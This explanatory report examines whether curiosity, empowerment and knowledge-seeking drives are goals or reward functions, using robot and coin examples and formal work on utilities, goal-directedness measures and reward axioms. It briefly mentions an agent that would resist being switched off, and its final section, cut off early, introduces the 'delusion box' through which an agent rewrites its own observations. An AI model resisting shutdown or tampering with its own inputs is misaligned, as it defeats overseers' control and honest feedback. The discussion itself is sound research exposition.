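# Are curiosity and empowerment goals, or reward functions in disguise?

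## The claim and the terms it uses

An intrinsic objective is one that an agent computes from its own knowledge, learning or control, rather than from a task someone has set for it. The two best-known examples are curiosity, a drive to gain information, and empowerment, a drive to keep control over what happens next. Engineers build both into learning machines, and both have older counterparts in the psychology of play and exploration. People still disagree about whether an agent with such a drive has a goal in the same sense as an agent with an assigned task.

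Two robots work in the same office building. One earns a point for every minute its battery is more than half full. The other earns points only when it learns something about the building, such as which doors lock and where the stairs lead. On one view, learning the building is a goal just as charging is, because each robot has a number to maximise and they differ only in what earns them points. On the opposing view, a drive to learn is a different kind of thing from a drive to stay charged, because a charged battery is a fact about the world, whereas learning is a change in the robot's own relation to the world.

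### Agents, beliefs and bits

An agent takes in observations and chooses actions. Here, the agent is the robot's control program. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them, such as "turn left at every junction". A state is the condition of the world at one moment, for example that the robot is in the corridor, the battery is at 40 per cent and door three is locked. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action.

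The robot usually cannot see the whole state, so its history, meaning what it has done and seen so far, matters. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) write a history as a sequence of action and observation pairs, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ). "Went left, saw a locked door" is a history of length one. Bayes' rule combines the history with a prior, the probabilities the robot started from, to give a belief, or information state, which is a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. After seeing three locked doors, the robot might give a probability of 0.8 to every door on the floor being locked. Another robot with the same prior and history would have the same belief.

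A reward function gives a number at each step, say 1 for each minute on the charger, and the agent maximises the expected sum of these numbers. Later rewards commonly count for less, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81. In this report, a utility function gives one number to a whole outcome or a whole history, such as 10 for a day that ends with a full battery and 0 for any other day. Expected utility is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities, so a route that ends the day with a full battery seven times in ten has an expected utility of 7.

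Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity X with probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*). If a robot's charger is equally likely to be in any of ten rooms, the robot therefore has about 3.32 bits of uncertainty about its location. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. A sign that shows whether the charger is in the first five rooms or the last five provides one bit of information about its location, while carpet colour provides none if it is unrelated to where the charger is.

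### Curiosity and empowerment

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model, a module that predicts how the environment will react to the agent's actions. An earlier design of his rewarded the controller whenever the model predicted wrongly. That design fails in a partly random environment because the agent keeps returning to things nobody could predict, such as a randomly flickering lamp. The 1991 system rewards improvement instead. Schmidhuber's "curiosity goal" is to maximise the expected discounted sum of changes in the reliability of the model's predictions. The system adds these changes to any external reward and trains one ordinary learning algorithm on the total. Other versions of curiosity use information gain, which is how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs.

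Empowerment has a different origin. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a utility function that would suit any organism without a designer tailoring it to each case. A bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, and they argued that all of these open up options. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves is better off on average. Empowerment measures this as the largest amount of information that an agent's possible actions could carry about its later observations. A robot where four open corridors meet has more empowerment than one in a locked cupboard, where every action leads to the same view. Empowerment depends on what the robot could bring about, so a robot can be highly empowered while standing still.

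Many objectives related to curiosity and empowerment now exist. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic objectives and sorts them by the quantity each uses to value experience. The curiosity family uses the errors or uncertainty in an agent's predictions, or its progress in learning to predict. The entropy family uses the distribution of visited states and favours an agent that spreads its visits widely. Empowerment belongs to the competency family, which uses the relation between an agent's choices and what follows them. Some algorithms mix these quantities, and Keller and colleagues present the taxonomy only as a way of organising the field.

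The dispute about goals depends more on what a reward takes as its input. Viteri and colleagues distinguish rewards that score the states an agent observes from rewards that score changes in its belief. A robot that paces the same ten rooms all day can score well on the first kind if the reward favors evenly spread visits, but score badly on the second because it may learn nothing after the first round.

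The word "intrinsic" has no settled definition. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reserves "extrinsic" for incentives that come from outside and relate directly to the desired task. Belikov calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from its own observations, without access to hidden properties of the environment, so the battery reward would be intrinsic if the robot could read its own battery gauge. In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) treat an extrinsic reward as a static function that does not depend on what the agent has already experienced. By that definition the battery reward is extrinsic, but the learning reward is not, because a second visit to a room earns less than the first.

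Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argued that all reward signals in an animal or a robot arise inside the body, whatever triggers them, and that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. Location therefore can't distinguish the two. This report uses "intrinsic" more narrowly, to mean an objective computed from the agent's knowledge, learning or control. A reward for battery charge doesn't qualify, even though the battery is inside the robot.

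### Four things that "it is just a reward function" can mean

The standard statement of the idea that goals are rewards is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004. It holds that we can usefully think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify what goals must be like for this to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes them as interpreting "goals and purposes" as a preference relation over possible outcomes. The conditions they arrive at are axioms on such preferences.

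Sutton's hypothesis is that any goal can be written as a reward. Calling curiosity a goal because it is a reward requires the converse, that anything that can be written as a reward is a goal, which is not part of the hypothesis. The hypothesis also does not specify what the reward may depend on. Barto treated this as an advantage, because the same learning process works whether the signal comes from food or from novelty. He quoted Schmidhuber's remark that curiosity gives "no need for devising a separate system". This is a strong point about the learning machinery, but two robots can share a learning algorithm and still differ in whether what they learn to do is the pursuit of a goal.

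"It is just a reward function" can in any case mean at least four things, from weakest to strongest.

1. *The behaviour claim.* There is some utility function that the agent's actions maximise. An observer may have made it up afterwards, and it need not resemble anything in the agent's design.
2. *The history claim.* The agent's stated objective is the expected value of a fixed utility over histories. In symbols, the score J of a policy π is J(π) = E[U(h)], where h is the history that π produces.
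3. *The belief claim.* That utility is a sum of step-by-step rewards, and each reward depends only on the agent's information state, or on the move from one information state to the next.
4. *The world claim.* The objective is a sum of rewards that depend on world states alone, as with the points for a charged battery.

The behaviour claim is about description. It requires even less than an account of goals that Sutton gave in a 2016 essay, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. As Matuschak summarises it in *Rich Sutton*, a system has a goal when it is useful for an observer to understand its behaviour in terms of one. The behaviour claim doesn't require this usefulness, since a utility function can fit behaviour perfectly without being useful to anyone.

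The history claim is about the objective as its designer wrote it down, and the key word in it is "fixed". Viteri and colleagues define an intrinsic objective very broadly, as anything that assigns a score to a policy. The history claim also requires each history to have its own number, the same whichever policy produced it, and the policy's score to be the average of those numbers. Suppose one morning's walk through the building is worth 5 if the robot would usually have gone elsewhere, and 2 if it takes that walk every day. Then the designer has not written down a fixed U, because the value of the walk depends on walks the robot did not take.

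Each claim implies the weaker ones. The average of a reward on world states, taken over the robot's belief, depends only on that belief. Given a prior, the history determines the belief. An agent that succeeds in maximising an expected utility over histories trivially behaves like one that does. None of the reverse implications holds in general.

One can turn beliefs into world states by counting them as part of the world. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes this move for hunger. Hunger looks like a property of the agent, but one can redraw the boundary between agent and environment so that hunger is part of the environment, and reward then depends on the environment. The same move is possible for the robot's memory chip, which is a physical object. But if the move is always available, the world claim adds nothing to the belief claim. From here on, "world state" therefore means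 how things are apart from what the agent knows or could do.

### What a goal may need besides a formula

Gershman accepts the formal point but still thinks the distinction is worth keeping. He contrasts "subjective functions", which are defined in terms of features of the agent, with objectives that are defined without them and so can apply to any agent. One can rewrite his two-level model, in which an agent first selects a goal and then pursues it, as a single decision process with a larger state, but he thinks the two-level version is easier to compute with and closer to how people behave.

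Defenders of a difference in kind need to say what a goal has that a mere drive lacks. The literature offers four candidates.

In one sense, a goal is a target outside the agent. A 1964 classification of everyday explanations of behaviour, which Barto cites, separates an internal urge from an external object or situation that acts as a goal. "Outside" has to mean that the target can be described without mentioning the agent's own knowledge and abilities. If it meant outside the robot's casing, the battery would not count. The charger fits this definition, but "whatever I do not yet know" does not, at least on its face, even though each thing the robot finds out is a fact about the building.

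A goal may also need a condition under which the agent has achieved it. Gershman models a goal as a particular state, with a reward of 1 for being there and 0 for being anywhere else, and wants the incentive to fade once the agent arrives. In 1959, the psychologist Robert White wrote that drives to explore seemed to lack such an end. Barto reports White's observations that these drives tend to decrease gradually, without a climax like the one eating gives to hunger, and that an increase in the drive can itself be rewarding. Barto contrasts searching for a particular web site, which ends when one finds it, with searching for the best-tasting wine, which in principle continues until one has tried them all. Many ordinary aims are similarly open-ended. A robot that earns a point for every minute it is charged never finishes either, so requiring an end condition would exclude some ordinary goals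 along with curiosity.

A third candidate is content that stays the same across environments. The battery robot still seeks a charged battery when it is moved to another building. The curious robot might head for the basement in one building and the roof in another, and even within one building it seeks different things from day to day. A possible reply is that the formula stays the same and only what satisfies it changes. Klyubin and colleagues presented this as the main attraction of empowerment, a single function that leads one creature to seek sugar and another to seek money. Whether that is one goal or many depends on whether a goal's content is the rule or the things the rule picks out, and the two sides of the dispute tend to assume different answers.

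The last is final value, which means that the agent wants the thing for itself and not for what it leads to. Intrinsic drives seem to meet this test best. Psychologists define intrinsically motivated behaviour as behaviour done for its own sake, and Aubret and colleagues give the example of a student who does his mathematics homework because he finds it interesting, while a classmate does it for the grade. But the designer's reasons can differ from the agent's. Schmidhuber introduced curiosity as a means of training a world model efficiently, but the controller he described maximises its curiosity reward for no further end. The test therefore has to apply to the agent's objective, and the answer may not be obvious for a robot that collects both curiosity rewards and task rewards.

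An objective can have some of the four marks without the others, and the marks do not correspond to the four claims. For example, an objective could be a utility over histories but have no outside target and no point of completion. For each drive, we therefore need to settle which of the four claims is true of it, what must be held fixed to make that claim true (such as the prior or the model of how the building responds), and which marks of a goal it has.

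## The twitching agent: every behaviour maximises some utility function

Every agent with a deterministic policy behaves in a way that maximises some utility function, and the proof takes only a few lines. This claim became well known through a dispute about artificial intelligence. According to so-called coherence arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste resources. For example, a robot that prefers the library to the kitchen, the workshop to the library and the kitchen to the workshop would use up charge moving between them and end up where it started. To rule out every loss of this kind, an agent must act as though it were maximising an expected utility, and some people inferred that a very capable AI would have to pursue goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with the objection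 that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, so it cannot imply behaviour we would call goal-directed.

### Building a utility function from a policy

Suppose a deterministic policy π names one action for every history. Let U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Over 100 steps, an agent that follows π collects a total of 100, and an agent that departs from π collects at most 99. So π maximises U, and we can define such a U for any deterministic policy.

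The construction needs a small change if an action can end the run early. Suppose π sends the robot down the stairs at step two and the fall breaks it. That robot collects 2, while one that avoids the stairs and then goes back to following π could collect 99. Giving 0 at every step after the first departure from π fixes this, because the second robot then collects only 1. If π tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the construction can only give both actions a 1, so tossing the coin scores no better than always picking the same action.

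A robot that only twitches, jerking its left arm on odd steps and its right arm on even ones, perfectly maximises its own U. But it does not want to twitch in any ordinary sense of "want". A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would look after its motors, stay near the charger and resist being switched off, and this one does none of those things.

A curious robot, which always opens the door behind which it expects to learn most, gets its U in the same way. U is 1 for opening door three after one history, 1 for climbing the stairs after another, and so on, with no reference to learning. A clockwork copy with no beliefs, built to make the same moves after the same histories, would have the same U. Because the construction treats the curious robot, the clockwork copy and the twitcher alike, it can't show that curiosity is a goal like any other, and it doesn't support the opposing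 view either.

### Coherence inside the agent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the construction but disputes what follows from it. One of her points is that although the construction shows that coherence alone rules out no behaviour, coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

Grace also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so finding a utility function that fits its behaviour doesn't show that it is coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with no usable morning classes, when $5 would have bought one. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing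 to things. But if it actually wants the user to have a good membership and more money, both the program and its makers have a reason to change it. Grace also compares two parked cars, one with a couple who are happy to sit there and the other with a couple who can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

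Grace guesses that such repairs usually leave an agent close to where it began. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire. It will then waste less and pursue one aim more forcefully. She does not claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She concedes that the arguments do not obviously apply to a creature that has no preferences beyond tendencies to behave in certain ways.

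Suppose the curious robot overrates basements and keeps using charge on trips that teach it little by its own measure. Pressure towards coherence would correct this and make it better at seeking information, without making it seek charge instead. The robot can also walk from the kitchen to the library to the workshop and back without being incoherent, because its history has changed in the meantime and there may be something new in the kitchen. Grace likewise allows that a creature can be coherent if it consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. Her argument gives a reason to expect drives to become more consistent once agents have them, but it doesn't settle whether a preference about one's own knowledge counts as a goal.

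### Which utility functions should count

Another reply to Shah is that a description in terms of utility is useful only if it predicts behaviour better, or more simply, than a description of the mechanism. A program that prints "left, right, left, right" predicts the twitching robot. A program that modelled the whole building, worked out what each jerk would lead to and chose the one with the highest U would still need to contain that pattern. It would be longer and predict no better. A drawback of this test is that its result depends on who is predicting. Someone who knows nothing about computers may best predict a laptop by treating it as if it wanted things.

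A stricter proposal is to admit only utilities over future states of the world, with no record of actions. This rules out the twitching robot's table, because a left jerk and a right jerk lead to the same state. The proposal also has to exclude ties, since a utility that gives every state the same number would still make every policy a maximiser. But a world state leaves out what the agent knows, so the proposal settles the dispute about curiosity by definition. It also excludes some ordinary human aims. Grace mentions the traveller who spends money to get to Paris and then more money to get back. Judged only by where she ends up, she has gained nothing for her money, although she wanted the trip itself.

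Filtering utility functions by simplicity is fairer. "One point for every bit learned about the building" is about as short as "one point for every minute charged", and both are far shorter than a table of moves. The comparison slightly understates the length of the curiosity utility, because the number of bits learned depends on the robot's prior, which a full statement must include.

These replies suggest two conditions for an informative reduction. Someone can write the utility function down before seeing the behaviour, and the function is shorter than a list of the behaviour. That list can be very long. With four possible moves and two possible observations at each step, there are 8¹⁰ histories of length ten (just over a billion), and the constructed U needs an entry for each. Either condition can be met without the other. A designer could meet only the first by writing out such a table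 in advance and building a robot to follow it. If an observer watched a robot turn at every wall and then said that it wants to avoid walls, that would meet only the second.

A utility that meets both conditions can be wrong. If we move the robot to a new building, we might predict from "one point per bit learned" that it will head for the unexplored annexe, but it might sit in the corridor instead. The constructed U cannot be wrong in this way, because we must already know what the robot does there before we can fill in the entries. Information gain can meet the first condition, provided the designer fixes the prior and the candidate models before the robot moves.

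### Two measures of goal-directedness

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison of descriptions into a calculation. It treats a system as either a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or an agent, which chooses actions that do well under some utility function. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates it according to how well it predicts the system's moves. In the most general version, a device with a description of ℓ bits gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter descriptions get more weight, and utility functions can be weighted in a similar way. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. Describing the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a device takes a huge list of numbers,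 but describing it as an agent takes little more than the goal of winning.

Their experiments used a small grid world with four coloured balloons at fixed positions. An agent's goal could only be to reach one of the balloons, while a device's next move could depend only on its last move and the kind of cell ahead. The calculation classed a straight path to a balloon as an agent's, at odds of more than 900 to 1. It also classed a clumsy path as an agent's, even though the path took 66 steps where 36 would have done. It classed running in circles and following walls as device behaviour. A random walk fitted neither description well and got a probability of 0.08 of being an agent's. A path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another looked like an agent's only when the model allowed for changes of goal.

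A curious robot would probably score badly with those four goals, because its route through unvisited corridors need not lead efficiently to any balloon. The device model would also fit poorly, because the robot can turn left at a junction on Monday and right at the same junction on Tuesday. The general framework can represent curiosity, however, because its utility functions take the whole trajectory as input, and the number of bits learned so far is a function of the trajectory, given a prior. An observer who left that function out would have to describe the robot as switching goals from one place to the next, and in the four-balloon model a switch at step 50 divides the probability of a path by about 200. A single curiosity goal avoids this penalty, so the method could give evidence on whether the robot has one goal or many.

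MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start from a utility function U and consider every level of success that an agent could reach under it. For each level they find the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume as little as possible about the agent. The score is how well the best of these policies, π′, predicts the real policy π, compared with a uniform guess:

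MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here d is a decision, s is what the agent can observe when it decides, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over all the decisions. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. If it always goes to the cheese, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable from where the cheese is. The score is 0 if the agent's decisions cannot affect anything that U depends on.

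When the utility function is unknown, one can choose a set of target variables and take the highest score that any utility function over them gives. If the targets include the agent's own actions, the trivial construction returns. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, given a rich enough class of utility functions. They avoid this by excluding actions from the targets, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

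A curious robot's score depends on the targets. Suppose the cheese is replaced with a room that the robot has not yet seen. Each morning the unseen room is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the robot, which remembers where it has been, always enters it. If the target is which room it enters, the score is 0, because a utility over "left" and "right" predicts the same odds every morning and the robot goes each way half the time. If the target is whether it has learned something, the score is 0.69. The twitching robot scores 0 on both targets, since jerking its arms neither moves it into a room nor teaches it anything. So MEG can distinguish the two robots, but only if the observer includes what a robot knows among the possible targets. MacDermott and colleagues plan to try utilities that take a neural network's hidden states as input, which might allow the targets to include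 an agent's beliefs.

A low score may also mean only that the task was easy. In a grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. Optimal policies then scored lower with respect to the true reward, because more policies do well on an easier task. Similarly, a curious robot on its first day in a building would learn something behind any door, so its choice of door is weak evidence that it is looking for knowledge.

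### What the axioms require

The two measures start from behaviour, whereas the axioms of Bowling and colleagues apply to a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories. Their first four axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Completeness.* For any two distributions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
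- *Independence.* Mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if it orders the distributions by the expected value of some utility function over histories. One run of behaviour can hardly show that an agent violates these axioms, because the agent never faces the same choice twice with the same history. But the axioms do restrict its preferences among gambles. Independence, for instance, excludes an agent that would rather toss a coin between two equally good rooms than enter either one. This matters for objectives whose best policies must be random.

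Given such a utility u, a reward follows at once. If t is a transition, meaning one observation and one action, then the reward for t after history h is r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h), the change in utility when t is added to the end of h. Bowling and colleagues regard this as the trivial case, since computing the reward may require a complete memory of the past. For a Markov reward, which in their setting depends only on the latest transition, they need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of u, it requires

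u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

In other words, putting the same transition t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The five axioms hold exactly when the utility has the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where the empty history has utility 0. This is a sum of Markov rewards with a discount that can vary between transitions.

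A simple form of curiosity breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose opening a door for the first time is worth 1, and opening it again or waiting is worth 0. Let t be opening door three. Opening door three is worth 1 more than waiting at the outset but no more than waiting after t, so γ(t) would have to be 0. Opening door four is worth 1 more than waiting both before and after t, so γ(t) would have to be 1. These preferences have a utility function over histories, but no reward that depends only on the latest transition adds up to it. The robot needs a record of which doors it has opened, and its belief can serve as one.

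Much simpler tasks have the same problem. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, which can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are to always move left, right, up or down, and no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

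A smaller case with two states and two actions shows why. The task is to take a different action in each state. Two policies do this. One takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and the other does the reverse. If both policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state. But then the two policies that take the same action in both states are also optimal, and the task was meant to exclude them.

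The theorem assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies and deterministic rewards, but failures aren't rare within those limits. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. A second, less troubling kind of failure occurs when a task requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches, because no reward can distinguish two policies that produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by ranking policies only by the histories they produce.

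They trace the two-state failure to their fifth axiom, and report that Abel and co-workers later removed it by building a richer state. On the grid, the state could include the direction of the first move, and the reward could be 1 for each move that repeats it. One could ask a child to "always walk the same way", and it would be odd to deny that this is a goal because its reward needs a memory. The lack of a reward for curiosity on world states is therefore not a good enough reason to think curiosity is different in kind.

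## The knowledge-seeking agent: information gain as a utility over histories

In 2011 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau defined a utility function for an agent that seeks only knowledge. He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that can learn to act in any environment a computer program could produce. AIXI gives every such program a prior probability, higher for shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau removed the reward, so the agent needs no teacher to supply it and aims only to explore its world completely.

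Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper from the same year, give a general form for agents of this type. Each agent has a prior ρ over programs, a utility u(h) for every history h, and a horizon function w(t, k), which sets how much the agent cares at step t about its utility at step k. The value of a history is

v_t(h) = w(t, |h|) u(h) + max over a of Σ_o ρ(o | ha) v_t(hao),

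where |h| is the length of h, a is the next action and o is the observation that follows it. The agent adds the weighted utility of its present history to the average value of what could come next, assuming that it goes on to act as well as it can. If u(h) is the latest reward, the result is a reward-seeking agent like AIXI. For the knowledge-seeker, u(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs that fit everything the agent has seen. Suppose eight equally likely programs could be controlling a building's lights, and one flick of a switch rules out six of them. Then ρ(h) falls from 1 to 0.25, and u(h) rises from −1 to −0.25.

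The history claim is therefore true of this agent by construction, and the reduction is an informative one.

### Surprise and information

Orseau's first design assumes that a program always returns the same observations for the same actions. Once the environment involves chance, there are two different things a knowledge-seeker could be after. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a value function for each. Let ν be a candidate environment, w(ν) the probability the agent now gives it, and e a sequence of observations the agent might receive up to some final step. Let ν(e) be the probability of e if ν is the true environment, and ξ(e) the average of these probabilities, weighted by w(ν). With the policy and the past left out of the notation, the two values are

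V_H = −Σ_e ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

V_I = Σ_e Σ_ν w(ν) ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

An entropy-seeking agent maximises V_H, the entropy of its own future observations, which expresses Orseau's original idea in bits. An information-seeking agent maximises V_I, the mutual information between the observations and the identity of the environment. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced the information-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) to handle randomness in the environment.

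V_H equals V_I plus the entropy that the observations would still have if the agent knew which environment it was in. That extra term measures only the environment's noise, so it is zero in a deterministic environment, where the two agents maximize the same quantity.

### A coin that may have two heads

Suppose a robot finds a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. It expects heads with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of two heads to 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. The information gain is the divergence of the new belief from the old:

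⅔ log₂(⅔ ÷ ½) + ⅓ log₂(⅓ ÷ ½) ≈ 0.08 bits.

If the coin lands tails, the robot knows the coin is fair, and the gain is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. The expected gain from one toss is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.31 bits.

These numbers define a utility over histories, with 0.08 for "tossed it, saw heads" and 1 for "tossed it, saw tails". They do not define a utility over world states, because the coin can land the same way when the robot tosses it with its camera off, and the robot then gains nothing.

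The numbers also change with the robot's prior:

| Prior probability that the coin is fair | Gain from heads (bits) | Gain from tails (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 3.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

A robot that was almost sure the coin had two heads values seeing tails about twenty times as much as a robot that was almost sure the coin was fair. A designer therefore has to fix the prior first, and the same is true of AIXI. In Leike and Hutter's version, each environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest description on a chosen reference machine, so choosing another machine would give the agent a different utility.

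Two battery robots with different beliefs about where the chargers are will plan different routes, but they put the same value on a full battery. The curious robot's prior, by contrast, determines both how likely each history is and how much that history is worth. A designer could copy these values into a fixed table and give it to a robot with different beliefs. That robot would have an ordinary fixed utility, but the utility would no longer measure what the robot itself learns.

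Now suppose there is a second coin on the desk, which the robot knows is fair. Tossing it teaches the robot nothing, so the information-seeker values it at 0 and tosses the suspicious coin for 0.31 bits. The entropy-seeker gets 1 bit from each toss of the fair coin but only 0.81 bits from its first toss of the suspicious one, of which 0.31 is information and 0.5 is noise. If it can make only one toss, it chooses the fair coin, even though it learns nothing from it.

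*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a software demonstration of AIXI and its relatives, shows the same contrast in a small grid world with a source of noise. The entropy-seekers got stuck on the noise and didn't explore, while the information-seeker explored normally. Schmidhuber's earliest curiosity design similarly favored unpredictable observations.

The two agents also differ in what they eventually learn. Leike and Hutter report that in deterministic computable environments, both agents' policies approach the best achievable value. The information-seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which AIXI in general does not do.

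### Adding up the gains

A robot usually makes more than one toss, so the score for its whole life has to combine many information gains. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) proved in *Planning to Be Surprised* that these gains add up in expectation. From any given history, the expected gain from the next two observations together equals the expected gain from the first plus the expected gain from the second. This matters for whether the utility is really fixed, because without it an agent that measured each new gain from its latest belief might depart from the plan that was best under its original prior. Sun and colleagues showed that when the lifespan is fixed, both ways of measuring gain lead to the same plan.

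The one-step gains along a single history do not sum to the overall gain. Suppose the suspicious coin lands heads and then tails. Heads gives 0.08 bits and makes it more likely that the coin has two heads. Tails then rules that out and gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The total is about 1.67 bits, although the robot started with only 1 bit of uncertainty and ended only 1 bit from its original belief. In a simulation with 1,000 random samples, Sun and colleagues found that the sum of one-step gains kept rising, while the distance from the original belief went up and down.

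They concluded that information gain is not a plain reward signal, because the sum of the per-step gains has no information-theoretic meaning after the fact. That is a good reason not to read the running total as an amount of knowledge, but it doesn't undermine the reduction to a reward function. For two tosses, scoring each history by the sum of its steps or by its total distance from the prior gives the same average, 0.55 bits. The agent chooses between policies by their averages, so the two utilities lead it to the same choices.

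The structure is clearer if the robot scores each step by the fall in its entropy. If b₀ is its starting belief and b_T its belief after T steps, the scores add up to

[H(b₀) − H(b₁)] + [H(b₁) − H(b₂)] + … + [H(b_{T−1}) − H(b_T)] = H(b₀) − H(b_T).

All the beliefs in between cancel. A single step can lower the robot's utility here. If the robot was 90 per cent sure that the coin was fair, seeing heads lowers its confidence to 82 per cent and raises the entropy of its belief from 0.47 to 0.68 bits, even though the information gain is positive. But the expected fall in entropy, over both heads and tails, equals the expected information gain.

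The starting entropy is a constant, so maximising the expected total information gain is the same as minimising the expected entropy of the final belief. The robot therefore has a preference about how certain its final beliefs are, rather than about the activity of learning. For example, if its life ends on Saturday, it does not matter whether it examined the coin on Monday or Friday.

So this kind of curiosity can also reach a point of completion, which White thought exploratory drives seemed to lack. The coin offers at most 1 bit in total, and the first tails gives the robot whatever information remains. If the coin has two heads, the robot never becomes certain, but after ten heads in a row only about 0.01 bits are left to gain.

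Whether the robot ever finishes learning depends on the question, however. Suppose the coin could have any bias between 0 and 1, all equally likely. Sun and colleagues showed that the expected information gain from T tosses then grows in proportion to log T. Each toss is expected to add less information than the one before, but the total has no limit, because the robot can always estimate the bias more precisely. Similarly, one of Aslanides's information-seeking agents was still exploring after 200 steps, long after it had visited every square it could reach, because it was still uncertain how likely each square was to contain a reward dispenser.

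The cancelling also requires the unknown thing to stay the same. If someone changes the locks every night, the robot becomes uncertain again each time, and its gains can add up to more than the entropy it started with.

Discounting makes less difference than one might expect. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bit learned now counts for more than a bit learned later, so the final belief no longer determines the score. But Sun and colleagues interpret the discount as a 10 per cent chance at each step that the agent has to leave the environment. Under this interpretation, the agent is still scored on the belief it ends with, and it learns quickly because it might have to leave at any step.

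Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has a moving deadline, which causes more trouble. At each step, it cares only about what it will know exactly m steps later. Suppose m is ten and the only thing left to learn takes five steps. By its present measure, the agent loses nothing if it waits one step before starting. At the next step the deadline has moved, and the agent again loses nothing by waiting, so it can put off learning indefinitely. Each choice maximises some utility over histories, but the choices don't all maximise the same fixed utility.

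### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau mainly wanted to know whether agents would deceive themselves. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it, such as a program that edits a robot's camera feed. Each action then has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. The agent does not initially know that it has a box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to think it probably does.

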